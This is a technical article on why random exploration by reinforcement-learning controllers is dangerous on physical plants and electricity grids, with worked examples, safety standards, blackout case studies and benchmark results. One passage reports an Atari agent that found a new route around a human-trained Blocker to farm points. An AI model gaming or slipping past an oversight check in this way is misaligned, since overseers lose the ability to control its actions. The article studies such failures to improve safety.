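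Wear can stay hidden for a long time. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a controller usually has no measurements of worn motors or of deposits in pipes. It can detect only that the pump has become less efficient, as though the environment had changed. Discounting makes the problem worse. With five-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a pipe failure a week after the action that caused it has less than two billionths of its full weight. And if the state contains no measure of fatigue, the agent cannot connect the failure with thousands of earlier pump stops. It will lower its value estimate for whatever action it took just before the pipe burst.

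### Permitted actions that are harmful together

Two actions can each be safe alone and dangerous in combination. A data centre gives a simple example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, model the temperature in the hot part of a server hall, once it has settled, as

T = T_in + kP/f

where T_in is the temperature of the supply air, P is the heat from the servers, f is the air flow and k is a constant. They use a limit of 32°C, since overheated servers may shut down. Suppose the servers warm the air by 6°C at full flow, and therefore by 12°C at half flow:

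| Supply air | Full flow | Half flow |
|---|---|---|
| 18°C | 24°C | 30°C |
| 24°C | 30°C | 36°C |

The hall stays within its temperature limit with either warmer supply air or the lower flow, but exceeds it by 4°C with both. Suppose separate epsilon-greedy controllers set the air temperature and the flow every 15 minutes, each choosing among four settings with ε = 0.1. If they normally choose cool air and full flow, one picks the warmer air with probability 0.025 and the other picks the lower flow with the same probability. Both happen in the same period about once every 17 days.

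The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in process plants, IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together. One of its examples is several vessels venting gas to the same flare at once.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of controls that change. If a plant has 20 controls with four settings each, there are 60 ways to depart from its usual settings by changing one control, 1,710 by changing two, and 30,780 by changing three. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that designers can program an agent to avoid a few known dangers, such as by making a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground, but that this is unlikely to work for a system with as many ways to fail as a power grid, where one failure can also set off others.

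### No reset

Repairing a physical plant after a failure can take years. After the 2009 accident at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant, engineers took until the end of 2014 to replace all ten turbine units. If one bad action by an agent caused similar damage, the agent might be unable to operate the plant or learn from it for years.

The convergence theorem for SARSA assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent damage. A burst pipe or a seized pump breaks this assumption, at least until someone repairs the equipment. An agent required to keep trying every action in every state will eventually try the one that causes the damage.

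Researchers can run many simulators in parallel, but they can rarely do this with physical plants because there is often only one, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out. Learning is therefore slow as well as risky. Wang and colleagues mention an agent for heating and cooling buildings that performed 500,000 interactions. At one interaction every 15 minutes, that would take 14 years on a single data centre. In the follow-up paper *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built simulated tasks that reproduce these difficulties, so that researchers can study them without a plant.

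### How often a rare accident happens

Controllers act so often that even a small chance of damage adds up quickly. If a controller makes a decision every h seconds, the expected number of damaging random actions per hour is

(3,600/h) × ε × q

where q is the fraction of random draws that cause damage. Take a decision every 30 seconds, ε = 0.01 and q = 0.001:

- The controller makes 2,880 decisions a day, and about 29 of them are random.
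- One random draw in a thousand causes damage, so damage occurs about once every 35 days.
- This is a rate of 0.0012 per hour, or about ten events a year.

An exploration rate of 1% is low for reinforcement learning. With a typical deep Q-network schedule, the agent would draw about 52,500 random actions in its first 35 days. If each had the same probability q of causing damage, about 52 of them would do so.

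Safety engineers set targets for a related quantity. IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for a safety function, which is a protective action such as shutting off a fuel supply when the pressure gets too high. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, lists the range of failure rates for each level when the function operates often or continuously:

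| | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| Damaging random actions in the example | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 35 days |

These ranges come from the second edition of the standard, published in 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third edition, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on its first part.

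The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour also applies to ordinary control systems, which run the plant but are not built as safety systems. Under IEC 61508, a designer who claims a lower dangerous failure rate for such a system must build it to that standard. For process plants, IEC rules also say that designers may not assume a lower rate for an ordinary control system. The example rate is 120 times this limit.

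The comparison is only illustrative, because the two rates measure different things. A SIL describes how often a protective function fails, whereas an agent that takes a random action is working as designed. Much of the damage might also be harmless to people. For example, a worn bearing costs money but is not a dangerous failure under the standard. The value of q is also invented, and on a real plant it could be zero for most of the day and much higher during the evening peak.

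The plant's protective systems would also stop many bad actions before they did harm. If every damaging action in the example triggered a shutdown system that works 99 times in 100, damage would occur about once in ten years. If an ordinary control system triggered the same shutdown system only 10⁻⁵ times an hour, damage would occur about once in 1,100 years. Frequent exploration therefore uses up much of the safety margin that protection provides.

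Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise against relying on a backup controller to rescue the agent. People can also undermine protection by failing to engage with safety features. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) attributes two accidents involving self-driving vehicles mainly to this failure, not to technical faults in the features.

Showing from experience that exploration is safe enough would take a long time. For the damage rate in the example to fall to 10⁻⁵ per hour, no more than one random draw in 120,000 could be damaging. By a standard statistical rule, the controller would need about 360,000 random draws without damage to show this with 95% confidence. At 29 draws a day, that would take 34 years, provided the plant did not change.

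### Jitter and distance

Holding each random action for longer reduces wear but takes the plant further from its starting point. Suppose each step raises or lowers the level in a tank by 1 cm. The agent picks the direction at random and keeps it for m steps before it picks again. Over N steps, the flow reverses about N/(2m) times, and the level typically ends √(Nm) cm from where it started. For 100 steps, the results are:

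| Steps per choice | Average number of reversals | Typical distance | Runs ending more than 40 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 cm | 1 in 30,000 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 cm | 4% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 50 cm | 63% |

If the tank level can safely vary by 40 cm, changing direction at every step will almost certainly keep it within limits, but this wears the valve. Keeping each direction for 25 steps reduces the wear, but the level then usually goes outside the limits.

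Holding each random action for longer also teaches the agent more about a slow plant. Raffin and colleagues point out that a physical system smooths out fast changes, so successive random commands partly cancel. An agent that changes its commands rapidly may wear out a valve while barely changing the tank level, and so learn little about how the plant behaves at other levels.

In López and Cruz's simulations, red noise moved a robot arm further and more smoothly than white noise, but they caution that strongly correlated noise can drive a robot into the edges of its workspace. A robot's designer usually knows where those edges are, but the limits of a water network or a reactor may be harder to find. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raises a similar concern that an agent following a consistently bad exploratory plan for a long time may do more harm than one taking scattered random actions.

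The better choice therefore depends on the plant. A large reservoir with a delicate pump can tolerate long, slow variations, but a reactor close to its temperature limit cannot. Unlike red noise, which changes gradually, εz-greedy jumps to a random action and later jumps back, so it can cause a pressure surge at each jump and a large drift in between.

Making every random change smaller reduces both wear and distance but slows learning. If measurement noise stays the same, halving the size of a change means the agent needs four times as many trials to estimate its effect equally well.

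## Why penalties do not keep a learner safe while it explores

A designer might leave the exploration rule unchanged and subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever an action harms the plant. Because agents maximize reward, they often learn to avoid harm this way, but the penalty cannot protect the plant while they are learning and may not protect it afterwards.

### The agent has to cause harm first

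A penalty lowers an action's estimated value only after the agent receives it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a basic limit on model-free agents, which learn values from experience without a model that predicts the effects of their actions. Without prior knowledge, such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one.

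An agent that learns a table of action values has to try each dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous, even if it has already tried a similar one. In a standard example from Sutton and Barto, an agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between these corners are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent can fall in 11 ways, by moving right from the start or down from any of the ten cells above the cliff, and the table has a separate entry for each. If all entries start at 0, an untried move always has a higher value than any move already tried, so an agent that keeps visiting these cells falls at least 11 times.

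A neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, but it still needs examples of the states it should avoid. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) compared a penalty for overheating with a method that corrects risky commands before they reach the cooling units. In simulations, the correcting method had 94.5% to 99% fewer violations, because the penalized agent had to experience enough overheated states to learn to prevent them.

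The designer also has to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose running a pump at full speed earns 1 more unit of reward per step than medium speed, but damages a seal once in 1,000 steps. The penalty discourages full speed only if it is greater than 1,000. A designer who believes the damage happens once in 100 steps might choose 500 to be cautious, and the agent would still learn to run the pump at full speed. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing useful if it is too severe.

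### Random draws continue after the agent has learned

Suppose the agent on the grid has learned the exact penalty for every fall. With ε = 0.1 and four moves, it still makes each non-greedy move with probability 0.025. If it walks along the edge, it passes ten cells where a random move down takes it over the cliff. It gets past all ten with probability 0.975¹⁰, or 78%, so it falls on about 22% of its walks. The start cell adds a little more risk, and the agent faces the same risks again after each fall, so it falls about once for every three times it reaches the goal.

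Q-learning learns this path because its update uses the value of the best action in the next cell. In a cell at the edge, the best action is to move right, so the low value of moving down has no effect on the update. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million would therefore change neither the path nor the number of falls.

SARSA's update uses the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes the fatal one. On average, each cell at the edge costs an extra 0.025 × 100 = 2.5, or 25 for all ten. Going round by the top row takes only four more moves, so SARSA learns a path through the upper part of the grid. If it uses the top row, the two methods compare roughly as follows:

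| | Moves in learned path | Falls per 100 episodes, ε = 0.1 | Average return, ε = 0.1 | Return without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 13 | 33 | −50 | −13 |
| SARSA | 17 | 3 | −22 | −17 |

SARSA earns more reward than Q-learning while exploration continues, but less once it stops. Almost all of SARSA's few remaining falls come from the start cell, which no path can avoid.

Sutton and Barto note that if ε falls gradually to zero, SARSA and Q-learning both end up with the shortest path, which runs along the cliff edge. SARSA stops taking the safer path because random steps become too rare to justify a detour. At ε = 0.001, the risk of randomly stepping off the ten edge cells lowers the expected return by only about 0.25 in total, while even the shortest detour lowers it by 2. A SARSA controller whose ε falls on a schedule may therefore learn to run closer to a hazard over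 time, leaving less room for disturbances unrelated to exploration.

### How long it takes to show that harm is rare

A designer might let the agent learn, wait for a long period without accidents, and then trust it. But rare harm takes a long time to measure, and the statistical rule behind the earlier estimate of 34 years shows why. If each exploratory action causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

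n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n exploratory actions without harm, the designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless exploratory actions. If one accident happens along the way, the total rises to about 470,000.

The calculation also assumes that p stays constant, but p often changes while an agent is still learning. Saunders and colleagues trained a neural network to play the video game Pong, with one zone at the bottom of the screen forbidden. Long after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a move into this zone still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. If one version of the network avoids the zone, that is little evidence that the version a thousand updates later will avoid it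 too.

### Forgetting disasters

These swings happen because a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training on ordinary states can overwrite what it learned from a disaster. A table, by contrast, keeps the value of a disastrous action until the agent takes that action again. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain why large penalties don't solve this. A deep Q-network trains on small random samples from a memory of recent steps, and that memory holds fewer disasters as the agent gets better at avoiding them.

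Suppose the memory holds a million steps and a disaster happens once every 100,000 steps. The memory then contains about ten disasters, and a training sample of 32 steps includes one of them about once in 3,100 samples. If the agent goes a million steps without a disaster, the memory contains none, and the estimates can drift until the agent tries the disastrous action again.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple problem to show this. An agent stands on a hill, moves left or right in small, slightly random steps, and earns more the higher it stands. If it goes too far in either direction, it falls off. The best rule is to climb when low and step back near the top. A deep Q-network quickly learned to do this, but with further training it began to move right from every position, and fell. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, which a perfect controller never fails to do, the network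 eventually failed at a constant rate.

In Pong, Saunders and colleagues tested whether such failures come from forgetting or from random choice. They counted how often a trained agent attempted to enter the forbidden zone while a separate program blocked the attempts. The agent normally samples its moves from its own action probabilities, much like Boltzmann exploration. They also tried always taking the most probable move, and turning learning off:

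| Attempts per episode | Sampled moves | Most probable move |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Learning off | 0.003 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, it kept trying to enter the zone even without random exploration. The attempts stopped only when the agent neither learned nor chose at random, but then it could no longer adapt to its plant. In a separate test, the researchers stopped blocking the agent and relied on a penalty too large for any later reward to offset. The agent rarely entered the zone, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero.

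Lipton and colleagues propose a remedy called intrinsic fear. Whenever a disaster occurs, the agent stores the states that led to it in a separate memory that it never clears. A second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers of these danger states and safe ones, and estimates the probability that a disaster is close. The agent subtracts this probability, multiplied by a constant λ, from its Q-learning target.

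On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. In the Atari game *Asteroids*, the fear model raised the score and reduced deaths. In *Seaquest*, the agent scored more but died about as often as before, perhaps because the extra reward outweighed the deaths. With this method, the agent no longer has to repeat disasters to remember them, but its memory of danger states starts empty, so it must still experience disasters to learn which states are dangerous.

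### Counting violations during training

Many researchers judge a learner by its final behaviour, which leaves out any damage it did while learning. Ray and colleagues recommend counting every unsafe event during training. Their test suite has 18 simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. OpenAI released the suite as *Safety Gym* in 2019 and gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

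The results fell far short of that goal. The best-behaved methods adjusted the penalty during training, raising it whenever the average number of unsafe events exceeded a limit. At the end of training, one of these methods exceeded the limit by only 3% as much as an ordinary agent without penalties. But over the whole of training, it had unsafe events about 25% as often as the ordinary agent, and its final return was only 24% as high. Much of that 25% may have been within the limit, which allowed 25 unsafe events in an episode of 1,000 steps, or 250,000 in a typical run of 10 million steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that model-free methods without a memory of past steps have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

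Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, present a newer benchmark with eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each agent for 500 million steps and called it safe if its final behaviour caused an average cost of less than 25 per episode. Three versions of the algorithm PPO were safe on the following numbers of tasks:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
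| No penalty | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Penalty adjusted in training | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A fixed penalty that worked on nearly all the easy tasks failed on most of the hard ones. Adjusting the penalty solved this problem, but the agent then earned low rewards. These results describe the agents only after training, not while they were learning.

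Researchers who do count violations during training find that many occur early. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that guarantees a minimum probability of safety, which competing methods do not. Even with this method, the agent breaks its limits while it learns, though much less often in the later stages.

### Learning from less than a disaster

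An agent can learn from near-misses instead of damage. If servers can tolerate 32°C, the designer might start the penalty at 30°C. But the penalty has to start early enough for the agent to recover. On the pole-balancing task, Lipton and colleagues first treated only the last few moves before a failure as dangerous. In some runs the agent kept failing, because by then it was too late to save the pole. They had more success when they treated the last 20 moves as dangerous. In the earlier reactor example, full cooling is no longer enough above 96°C, so a penalty that starts at 105°C would come too late. Other kinds of damage, such as pipe fatigue, may give no warning at all.

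A wider margin also lowers performance if the plant runs best near its limits. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues proved that an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λ times the share of time the best policy spends in the danger zone. If λ is 0.5 and the best policy spends 10% of its time there, the agent loses at most 0.05 per step.

The agent could also use a model to predict harm it has never experienced. Wang and colleagues found that a general neural network could predict temperatures in overheated states only if it had data from those states, which the agent is meant to avoid. An equation based on the physics of heat, fitted only to records of safe operation, predicted unsafe states accurately. This works only where engineers know the physics well enough. The simple version assumes the air in the hall is evenly mixed, and halls with hot spots need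 a much more detailed simulation of the airflow.

Learned models can also reduce violations. *CAPSULE* (2026) trains a model of a simulated robot's movements on existing data before the agent starts to learn, then uses that model to adjust risky actions. Violations fell substantially on every task but did not disappear. The counts come from ten test episodes after each training update, so they do not show how often the agent broke its limits while collecting its training data.

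### A person who blocks the action

Human supervision can prevent even the first accident. In the method that Saunders and colleagues tested on three Atari games, a person watches every frame together with the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty, so it learns from the catastrophic action without carrying it out. After four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, takes over for as long as the agent runs.

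Unsupervised agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised agents had none in Pong or in Space Invaders, where they were forbidden to shoot their own barriers, and they still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The method did less well on *Road Runner*, where the agent must not lose a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment lets the agent replay part of that level and collect more points. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's training examples, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to one in 10,000 frames. The rate without supervision was one in 200.

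A person could prevent all these catastrophes at the last moment. A supervisor who sees only the next action may not be able to stop a slow loss of control that began an hour earlier. The supervisor also needs enough time to react, so the researchers slowed the games down.

The greatest cost is the supervisor's time. Saunders and colleagues calculate it as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

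For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The total was low because an untrained agent often attempts catastrophes. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching. Starting with a safer agent therefore makes the Blocker harder to train.

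On a slow plant, collecting the observations would take longer than judging them. If a pump controller acts every five minutes, the 20,000 observations used for Pong would take 69 days to collect. If it attempts a catastrophe once in every 100,000 actions, collecting 120 examples of such attempts would take 114 years.

Saunders and colleagues suggest asking for human judgment only when the agent nears danger or an unfamiliar state, but the program that decides when to ask must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a more recent method for robots that treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward, and another that stores the person's corrections as training data. Such systems generally still need an operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the right action. In the UniIntervene++ system, a second learning agent does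 the last two tasks, but a person stays ready to take over.

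## Random exploration on an electricity grid

A person standing by to take over can help only if there is time to act. On an electricity grid, one switching action can overload a line at another substation, and the failures that follow can split a continent's grid in less than half a minute.

### How one switching action spreads

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from power stations to towns and cities. Its lines meet at substations, where operators can connect and disconnect them. Every line has a thermal limit. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) states that an overloaded line can overheat and sag dangerously close to the ground, or damage transformers and cables. Automatic devices called protective relays therefore disconnect, or trip, a line that carries too much current.

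Operators cannot send power from a particular power station along a particular line. The power divides among all the available paths according to the laws of physics, so when one line trips, its share moves onto the others. Suppose a city depends on three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW:

| City's demand | Load on each of three lines | Load on each of two lines | Load on one line |
|---|---|---|---|
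| 180 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW | 180 MW |
| 240 MW | 80 MW | 120 MW | 240 MW |

When demand is 240 MW, all three lines are within their limits, but if one trips, the other two overload and trip as well, and the city loses its supply. Engineers call such a chain of failures a cascade. They guard against it with the N−1 criterion, which requires that no single likely failure start a cascade. The city's supply meets this criterion at 180 MW but not at 240 MW.

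A random action can break the criterion without doing any visible harm. If an exploring agent disconnects one of the three lines when demand is 180 MW, the other two carry 90 MW each, and the agent's reward may hardly change. But if a storm then took out a second line, the last one would have to carry all 180 MW, and the city would lose power. The grid could have withstood the storm if the agent had not already disconnected a line.

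### Eighteen seconds in November 2006

A disturbance in Germany shows how fast a cascade can develop. The official report is *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe. People made the switching decisions, with no learning agent involved, but the last decision was of a kind that reinforcement learning agents now practise in simulation.

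- **21:38:** The operator E.ON Netz began disconnecting a double line across the river Ems so that a new ship could pass. The load on another line, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, rose by more than 600 MW.
- **22:05 to 22:07:** The load on that line rose by a further 100 MW and passed the warning level of RWE, the operator at its other end.
- **22:08:** RWE telephoned E.ON to ask for urgent action.
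- **22:10:11:** E.ON joined two busbars, the conductors in a substation to which lines connect, to relieve the line.
- **22:10:13:** The line tripped, and other lines followed.
- **22:10:28:** The European grid split into three parts.

E.ON's staff expected the busbar connection to lower the current by about 80 amperes. They relied on experience and did not calculate the effect. Later simulations showed that the connection raised the current by 67 amperes, because the power divided among the available paths differently than they had expected. They had also overlooked that the relays at RWE's end of the line would trip it at 2,100 amperes, rather than the 3,000 set at their own end.

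The failure then spread from lines to generators and customers. The western part of the grid lost about 9,000 MW of imports, equal to 5% of its own generation. A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and here it fell from 50 to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. Many small generators disconnected automatically at the low frequency, which worsened the shortage. Operators' defence systems, almost all of them automatic, cut off about 17,000 MW of demand to stop the fall. More than 15 million households lost power. The operators took 38 minutes to reconnect the three parts of the grid.

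Once the load on the line passed RWE's warning level, the operators had at most about five minutes to reduce it before the line tripped, and no time to stop the cascade afterwards. An agent running the grid and acting every five minutes could have observed a single working grid at one step and three separate grids at the next.

### Learning on a simulated grid

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out that reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so an agent cannot train on the physical network. Researchers therefore built Grid2Op, an open-source simulator. It supports the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, a series that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019.

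*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the version for the 2020 competition. The state includes the flow on every line, the generation and demand at each substation, and how long any line has been out of service. The agent acts every five minutes. It can disconnect or reconnect lines, change which busbar the equipment in a substation connects to, or adjust power stations. An episode lasts a week, or 2,016 steps, and ends early if any customers lose their supply.

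The agent can choose from more than 70,000 switching actions. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 makes about 200 random draws a week, so it would need nearly seven years to make as many draws as there are actions. Even then, it would have tried most actions only once or twice, or not at all, and the conditions would have been different each time.

The simulator gives an agent more time to correct an overload than a real grid can. In the first competition, an agent had two steps to clear an overload before the line tripped, and *HUGO* (2024) describes a later rule of three consecutive steps. These limits amount to 10 to 15 minutes, whereas the line in Germany tripped two seconds after the busbar connection. Grid2Op also calculates how flows settle after each action, but not the rapid changes of frequency before they settle. Because the simulator leaves out these dangers, an agent's survival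 in it is weaker evidence that the agent is safe than a failure would be that it is dangerous.

### Doing nothing, acting at random and acting well

On a healthy grid, the best action is usually to do nothing. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) reports on the first competition, which used a small grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. An agent that never acted survived most of the time and did much better than one that acted at random. The organisers included some scenarios without overloads to catch agents that acted randomly, and others in which the overloads disappeared by themselves to catch agents that overreacted.

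Two of the leading teams handled this differently. One gave its agent a rule to do nothing while every line was below 80% of its limit, and had it simulate an action before taking it. The other let its agent explore first in an easy mode, where overloads could not end the episode, and then switched to the full rules. Both agents completed all ten test scenarios, but on a larger set of month-long scenarios, the first failed 5 times and the second 11.

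Doing nothing fails when a line's overload does not clear by itself. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) compared several kinds of agent on two small grids, with and without an opponent that attacks lines. The do-nothing agent did worst in all four settings.

The 2020 competition used larger grids. Doing nothing scored 0, an immediate blackout scored −100, and completing a scenario scored 80, with up to 20 more points for low operating costs. The winning team, from Baidu, averaged 59 when an opponent disconnected lines and 51 when the mix of energy sources was unfamiliar. All of the top ten teams in both parts of the competition used the simulator to check actions before taking them. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) later compared agents on 24 scenarios, each repeated 30 times, and found that only a handful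 of the scenarios had an agent that completed them in all 30 runs.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, give survival times for an agent that picks every action uniformly at random. They compared it with an agent trained with PPO, and with their own method, which adds a prediction of overloads to PPO. They tested each on five new episodes per grid. A full episode was 2,017 steps, or one week:

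| Average steps survived | Small grid | Medium grid | Large grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.6 | 42.6 | 13.2 |
| PPO | 1,679 | 1,391 | 113 |
| PPO with overload prediction | 2,017 | 1,774 | 435 |

The random agent lasted about 8 minutes on the small grid, three and a half hours on the medium one and an hour on the large one. The large grid also had an opponent that could attack up to three lines at once, so the agent did not cause every failure there. Some episodes may also have ended early because the simulator's power-flow calculation found no solution, which usually points to a voltage problem but is not the same as a blackout.

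An epsilon-greedy agent acts at random much less often. A rough estimate of how long it would last assumes that the same number of random actions ends an episode, however many good actions come between them. With ε = 0.01, the agent would make 1.6 random draws in 160 steps, so it would last about 13 hours on the small grid. On the large grid it would last four and a half days, unless the opponent ended the episode first. A good policy might lengthen these times by repairing some of the damage between draws, but it might also shorten them by running the grid closer to its limits.

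### Predicting overloads before acting

The method of Dogoulis and Cordy avoids most bad actions by estimating their effects in advance. It works as follows:

1. While the most heavily loaded line is below a set threshold, the agent does nothing.
2. When a line reaches the threshold, a neural network predicts, for every permitted action, how heavily loaded the worst line will be one step later.
3. The agent keeps only the actions with the lowest predictions: 64 out of 209 on the small grid and 512 out of about 67,000 on the medium one.
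4. It chooses among these at random, combining the predictions with the preferences that it has learned from reward.

The combination in the last step uses what Dogoulis and Cordy call a Gibbs prior, which gives each action a weight proportional to

exp(−predicted loading/τ)

This is the Boltzmann rule with predicted overload in place of estimated reward. Suppose τ is 0.05 and three actions have predicted loadings of 90%, 100% and 130% of the limit. The first gets about 7 times the weight of the second and about 3,000 times that of the third. Unlike an ordinary Boltzmann agent, this agent does not have to try the third action to learn to avoid it, if the prediction is right.

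Dogoulis and Cordy trained the network on the simulated results of actions in stressed conditions, so the harmful trials took place in the simulator. The network predicts only one step ahead and can miss an overload that builds up later.

On the small grid, the method did as well as an exhaustive search that simulated every action, and took a sixth of the time. On the medium grid, it earned 95% as much reward as the exhaustive search and was about 200 times as fast. On the large grid, it kept the grid running for about 36 hours on average, compared with 60 hours for a specialised agent based on the winner of a 2023 competition. Part of the gap may be because Dogoulis and Cordy allowed only one action per step, while the rules of the large grid allow several.

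Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, places the check after the agent's choice. A high-level policy proposes either doing nothing or disconnecting one line. A filter then simulates the proposal one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. Malik trained the policy with PPO on a grid with 14 substations and then tested it in episodes of at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours. In 20 of these episodes, a line failed at the start:

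| After a line failure | Average steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| High-level policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter made the ordinary policy last three times as long, but it did not keep the lines within their limits, because it can block an action that would cause an overload but cannot relieve one already caused by a line failure. With the high-level policy, the filter blocked only one action in every four episodes, so most of the further improvement probably came from the policy.

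Malik also tested a random agent with the filter, without any line failures. It lasted 102 steps on average, compared with 164 for the trained policy without a filter and 188 for the trained policy with one. Random exploration was therefore harmful even when a simulator checked every action. The random agent in the tests by Dogoulis and Cordy lasted 1.6 steps, but it could also rearrange substations, so the two results are not comparable.

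These results need confirmation. On a larger grid that the agents had not trained on, all four versions lasted the full 200 steps, including the ordinary policy without a filter, so that test shows no gain in survival from either component. The paper describes the filter inconsistently, saying in one place that it searches for the safe action closest to the proposal and in another that it does nothing. The text still includes a note about inserting the figures. Malik's tests, like those of Dogoulis and Cordy, all took place in Grid2Op, where the filter can use the simulator to predict what the simulated grid will do. On a real grid, the filter's model of the grid would contain errors.

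### When voltage control makes things worse

Grid operators also have to keep the voltage within a safe range. They do this largely by controlling reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

Rising voltage can also cause cascading failures. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. The official investigation report, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), found a combination of causes, none of them a learning agent. Voltage rose quickly, and at 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. The generators there had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss pushed the voltage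 higher and caused other generators to trip. Within 24 seconds of the first trip, Spain had lost all its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco.

Operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting more of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Only 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff, who had to switch them by hand, ran out of time. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, operators had calmed oscillations in the half hour before the blackout by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage.

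It might seem that a faster automatic controller would solve the problem, but one that reacts too strongly can make the voltage unstable. Suppose the voltage is off target by an amount e. At each step, the controller changes the reactive power by k times e in the direction that reduces the error, and each unit of reactive power changes the voltage by x. The next error is then

e′ = (1 − kx) e

The error shrinks only if kx lies between 0 and 2. If kx is 0.5, the error halves at every step. If kx is 1.5, the controller overshoots, but each error is still half the size of the last. If kx is 2.2, each error is 20% larger than the last and in the opposite direction, so a deviation of 1% grows to about 6% in ten steps.

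Two controllers that are stable alone can be unstable together. For example, if kx is 1.2 for each of two solar plants on the same line, either plant alone would cut a voltage error to a fifth of its size in one step. But if each plant also affects its neighbour's voltage 80% as much as its own, and both start with the same error and respond at once, the total correction is 1.2 + 0.96 = 2.16 times the error. The error then changes sign and grows by 16% at every step.

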